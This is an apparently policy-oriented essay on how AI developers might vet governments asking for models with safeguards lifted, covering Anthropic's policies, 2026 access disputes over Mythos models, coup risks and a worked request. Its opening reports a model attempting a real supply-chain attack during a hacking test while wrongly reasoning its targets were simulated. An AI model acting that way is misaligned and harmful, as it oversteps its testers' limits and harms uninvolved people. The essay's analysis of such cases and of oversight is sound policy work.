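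Authorised use can also go wrong when nobody gives a bad order. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that the victims rely on. The targets were real people with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The institute's permission and good purpose did not prevent the attempt, so an assessor also needs to know how an agency will contain the model.

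### States as threats in Anthropic's policies

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could help "moderately resourced" state weapons programmes, which it assumed already had experts. A model could reach this threshold by, for instance, designing a new weapon or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic expected such a model to need an ASL-4 standard, which the company had not yet written.

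The words "moderately resourced" matter because a great power's weapons laboratories presumably know much of what a model could tell them, while a smaller state could learn a lot. On this reasoning, an assessor should look harder at a small country's biodefence laboratory than at a large country's, even if the small country is better governed.

In the same policy, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not the most determined ones, who single out the company with new techniques or recruit an insider. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

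The same reason could support an exemption, because if a model adds little to what a powerful state can already do, exempting that state's virologists from a classifier adds little danger. But this argument holds only while models stay below the threshold for state programmes, and Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. The NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that a model can add a lot to a powerful state's hacking. The exclusion also limits what a refusal can achieve, since a state that Anthropic turned down might try to steal the model.

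Version 3.4 has no threshold for state weapons programmes. For the closest threshold, on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. Anthropic mentions states explicitly at the automated-research threshold, where it recommends that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

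The plain wording of this recommendation covers a state that is a customer, though that isn't obvious. An agency that uses the model is a state-backed user, and the recommendation covers harm done through "usage of product surfaces", the ordinary ways of reaching a model. Anthropic makes no exception for users the developer has approved.

However, the measures Anthropic suggests for meeting the recommendation are aimed at outsiders. They should make it hard for well-resourced attackers to jailbreak the model, steal it or access it without authorisation. An exempt agency doesn't need to do any of these things, so a developer could adopt every suggested measure and still have no argument about the agency it had approved.

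A copy on an agency's classified network is harder to categorize, because it may be neither a product surface nor a stolen copy. Anthropic also says that actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights. That statement concerns theft, not use, and no regime now in force clearly qualifies, so a developer would be stretching it by applying it to a friendly government.

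The best reason for including customers is the threshold's purpose. Anthropic set the threshold for fields, including weapons development, where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A state could disrupt that balance as much by buying this research capacity as by stealing it.

### Five questions for an assessor

Asking whether a government is trustworthy in general leads quickly to an argument about politics. An assessor can get further by asking five questions about the request:

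- Which state is asking?
- Which of its agencies would use the model?
- What would the agency use it for?
- What law permits that use?
- Who oversees the agency, and can they see what it does?

An assessor vetting a state would want to know not only whether it is an ally, but also whether its courts rule against the government and the government obeys them, whether officials have used surveillance tools on opponents, and whether the state is suspected of running an offensive weapons programme. The assessment can also become outdated, since a three-year contract may outlast the government that signed it.

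The agency matters because a state's agencies do very different jobs. The NSA has an obvious use for a way into a foreign ministry's computers, while CISA has little. The hardest cases are agencies that both defend and attack, since a flaw found by the defensive staff is just as useful to the offensive staff. The assessor should therefore ask which unit will hold the accounts and who else will receive its findings.

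"Cybersecurity" is too vague an answer to the question of how a state will use a model. It covers scanning a water company's network with its consent, which is defence, but also building a store of unreported flaws, which is preparation for attack. An agency could use the same prompts for both, so the most revealing question is often what it will do with the flaws the model finds.

A legal basis is necessary but not sufficient, because a state can write its own laws. A public statute that names the activity and sets limits is much better evidence than a broad executive power or a secret order. The assessor should also check whether the limits protect foreigners, because many surveillance laws mainly protect a country's own residents.

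Oversight works only if it comes from outside the chain of command. A committee that receives a yearly summary may learn nothing about a model. An inspector with engineers on staff, the right to read the logs and the power to stop a programme is a real check. Without effective oversight, nobody will test the state's other promises.

### What developers have asked governments so far

Anthropic has published the most on this, though mainly about exceptions to its usage policy rather than exemptions from safeguards. In 2024 it described exceptions that allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models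 under the baseline ASL-2 standard, and Anthropic promised to evaluate the partnerships regularly.

An Anthropic help page on these exceptions went further and listed factors the company would weigh, including the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse, and how much independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency. These factors are close to the five questions. But Anthropic did not explain how much oversight is enough and has not published an assessment of any agency.

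The current usage policy gives Anthropic more discretion. It no longer limits such exceptions to ASL-2 models, and a government contract could relax any of its bans, including those on battlefield management, predictive policing, facial recognition, and identifying content for a government to censor. Anthropic may well refuse to relax them, but the policy doesn't require it to refuse.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI barred the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might not rule out legal monitoring. A developer that bans only unauthorised surveillance lets the state decide, through its own laws, what the ban covers. Anthropic restricted domestic surveillance more broadly.

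The table compares the published criteria with the five questions. The three companies wrote their criteria for different purposes, so a gap may mean only that the subject didn't come up.

| Question | Anthropic, for usage-policy exceptions | OpenAI, for trusted access | xAI, for full functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state? | One in a supported region | One where the programme is on offer | Silent |
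| Which agency? | Selected individually, by public mission | Details of the applicant organisation | "Government agencies" |
| For what use? | In 2024, foreign intelligence analysis | The intended use, on systems the user may test | Silent |
| Under what law? | The agency's legal authorities | Mainly the system owner's permission | Silent |
| Overseen by whom? | Independent and democratic bodies | For biology, the institution itself | Silent |

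### Checking answers that are secret

A developer can answer the first two questions, and often the fourth, from public information. The third and fifth are harder because an agency can describe a use truthfully in its application and then classify everything it does afterwards. If the developer can't see the logs, someone else has to check whether the agency's actual use matches its application.

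The agency's own lawyers and inspectors have the clearances and know the systems, but they may answer to the same leadership that ordered the work. Legislators and judges are more independent. In the US, the congressional intelligence committees can demand classified information, and a special court approves some kinds of surveillance. Neither was designed to read thousands of exchanges with an AI model, and neither would normally report its findings to the model's supplier.

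A developer could employ people with security clearances and have them examine a sample of logs on the agency's premises. This would work well for spotting drift from the original agreement, which these staff would know. If they found something wrong, though, they could not tell the public and might not be allowed to tell their own chief executive. They could usually recommend that the company not renew the agreement, but without giving the reason.

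Outside evaluators could also do the vetting, but the ones with suitable access are moving closer to the state. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, observes that some have begun to lean towards national-security work so that they can develop methods alongside government institutes. An evaluator that depends on an intelligence service for clearances and contracts isn't well placed to report on that service.

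The technical compromises developers offer to businesses with zero data retention don't solve the problem either, because an agency carrying out an unlawful order would not report the alerts.

The most practical arrangement is probably for an independent inspector to read the logs and tell the developer, at regular intervals, only whether the use stayed within the agreed terms, which reveals no secrets. If the inspector reports a breach or doesn't report on time, the developer restores the safeguards. It can do that only if it still controls the model, which is a strong reason not to give the state a copy.

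### How foreign governments fared in 2026

Foreign governments' experience in 2026 helps test whether anyone asked questions like these. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and that the BSI had not been able to test the model.

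The position had hardly changed a month later. On 12 May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not use the model to test their defences. The White House was objecting to a wider release at about this time, so it's unclear how much of the decision was Anthropic's.

*EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 in about June. But within days of the model's release, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access. Officials had found ways round the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Two weeks later, Washington eased the block, starting with American organisations it considered "trusted",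 the word quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It cleared the model more generally around 1 July, after what *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) describes as a cyber review.

*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's first selected partners. The export block accounts for less than three weeks of that delay. In *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an EU spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic but did not explain the delay. By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the EU could not use. ENISA already had GPT‑6 Astra, which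 OpenAI had begun giving to selected organisations only a week earlier.

In 2024 Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before the launch on 1 September 2026, although similar US organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

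Later that month, news emerged of a wider restriction, a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from the British testers. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". It isn't publicly known whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1.

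The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute later tested GPT‑6.2 Astra, which came out in November, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

There is some sense in securing American systems first, because a model that finds flaws in common software is most dangerous before the makers have fixed them, and each new holder could leak it. But British and European hospitals run much of the same software, so the delay protected American defenders and disadvantaged British and European ones. It also kept out a capable tester. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute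 has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

Of the five questions, only the first seems to have had much influence on these decisions. The reported grounds were American security and the nationality of the companies. No public account mentions anyone examining what ENISA may legally do, or who would notice if the BSI misused a model. Allies can't easily prepare better answers, because the US does not publish its procedure for reviewing models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

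### The case for trusting governments by default

Supporters of default trust can point out that a government agency is already more accountable than most customers. A security firm answers to its owners and clients, while an intelligence service in a working democracy answers to ministers, legislators, auditors and courts, and its staff can go to prison for misusing what they know. A developer's questionnaire adds little to this oversight and may duplicate the work of people with far more information.

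Agencies also have urgent duties, such as responding to an attack on a power company, that they can't put off until a developer finishes its review. CISA's two-month wait for Mythos Preview and ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 left public defenders without tools that some private companies already had. Slow vetting also harms people, though it's hard to identify them.

Some work is lawful only for governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states keep small amounts of banned agents to develop protection against them, and nuclear weapons designs are secret even from most officials. A laboratory doing this work needs the answers that classifiers are designed to block. No private company could show the same need, and few people at an AI developer have the security clearance to hear it explained.

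These arguments are strongest for narrow, defensive requests. A public laboratory testing protective masks against nerve agents has a legal mandate, a limited purpose and inspectors. The arguments are weaker for an intelligence service that wants access to every model for unspecified purposes, because its legal accountability depends on overseers knowing what it does.

### Power over the state, and who may judge it

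The main argument against default trust is that whoever controls a state may use it to take power illegitimately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set this out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Leaders who try to seize or keep power unlawfully have always needed people such as soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because those people refused. If AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

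The report describes three dangers. A leader could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities such as hacking, strategy and weapons design that nobody else can match.

Exemptions bear most directly on the last of these. If one agency secretly holds a restricted model with its safeguards lifted, a few people have abilities that the legislature, the courts and the opposition don't. Refusals can also be a check on abuse. A model that refuses to compile files on opposition politicians obstructs a leader who wants them, much as an official who refused would. An exemption that is too broad removes that obstacle along with the refusals that hinder honest analysts.

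Anthropic addresses a similar danger inside AI companies by recommending controls at the automated-research threshold that are strict enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from getting around an internal usage policy. It does not recommend equivalent controls for a head of government whose agencies use the model.

Vetting should depend on the use, because full vetting would be out of proportion for most requests. Sixty analysts checking the power grid for weaknesses, for example, are not going to overthrow a constitution. The danger grows when access is broad, secret and exclusive, and when the agency has power over people at home. A police or interior ministry in a stable country may therefore need closer vetting than its army's virologists.

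A more serious reply is that companies have no standing to judge elected governments. Voters chose the government and can remove it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers, who have shareholders, rivals and political opinions. Letting them decide which lawful policies a state may carry out with the best available tools would move power from the public to a private firm, and people who worry about concentrated power should object to that too.

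In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* recounts. One can see this as a supplier overruling a democracy's armed forces, or as a company declining to sell one service to a customer that could buy it elsewhere. The second description fits better while several developers offer comparable models. It would fit much less well if one company had a long lead, because its refusal would then come close to a veto.

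An assessor who asks what law permits a use, and who oversees it, is checking that the elected legislature approved the use and that somebody independent can confirm it. She isn't replacing the voters' judgement with the company's, so the argument about standing also proves less than it seems to. Her questions are easy to answer for a government that has both legislative approval and independent oversight. Winning an election doesn't give a government much democratic authority for the request if it has neither.

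It would still be better if companies didn't write the vetting criteria. A legislature could set conditions for government use of unguarded models that apply to every supplier, so an agency couldn't switch to the least demanding one. Anthropic itself favours having third parties judge developers' safety arguments, with countries harmonising their standards. But if that third party is a national regulator, it belongs to the same state as the agency. International inspection would avoid this, though few intelligence services would accept it. Until a legislature acts, the only vetting available is the developer's own, which is imperfect.

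### One request, worked through

The security agency of a mid-sized democracy might ask Anthropic for a Mythos model with its cyber classifiers switched off. Sixty staff would use it to look for ways into the control systems of the country's electricity companies. Because the work is classified, the agency would want to run its own copy and keep the logs.

The state has free elections and good relations with the US government, which could block the deal. But three years ago, officials put spyware on opposition politicians' phones. A court ruled this illegal and the government stopped. The ruling counts in the state's favour because it shows that the courts work, but such spying is also the misuse to guard against.

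The agency has a defensive branch and an interception branch under one director, and the interception branch ran the spyware. The assessor would therefore limit the accounts to the defensive branch, list the sixty users by name, and forbid them from sharing access with colleagues. If access can't be separated in this way, she should end the assessment at this point.

The assessor has little reason to object to the stated use. The electricity companies have agreed in writing, and there are only eleven, so the agency can register every target in advance. After the UK institute's incident, she would also want the tests cut off from the open internet. But the agency wants to decide case by case whether to tell software makers about flaws in products used worldwide. That would let it stockpile ways into other countries' power grids, so she asks it to report every flaw within 90 days unless a judge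 approves a delay.

The legal basis is a published cybersecurity act that allows testing with the operator's consent. The agency mentions a classified order that gives it wider powers. The assessor can't read the order, so she bases the agreement on the act alone.

Oversight is the weak point. A parliamentary committee gets only a yearly summary. An independent inspector may read any record but has no engineers, so could not tell a permitted exploit from a forbidden one. The assessor asks the government to give the inspector two engineers, who would sample the logs each month and confirm to Anthropic that the use stayed within the terms.

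Given these answers, a reasonable decision is to approve the exemption for six months and refuse the separate copy. Anthropic would host the model in an approved government cloud, keep the biology classifiers on, and restore the cyber classifiers if a monthly confirmation did not arrive. If the agency rejected the inspector's role, Anthropic could still offer it the same model with the classifiers on.

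A request from the same sixty people to look for ways into a neighbour's power grid should be refused. The neighbour hasn't consented, the cybersecurity act doesn't cover the work, and the inspector has no authority over foreign operations. The original approval could also lapse. If a new government abolished the inspector's office, the next confirmation would not come and the classifiers would go back on, even though the staff, targets and software hadn't changed.
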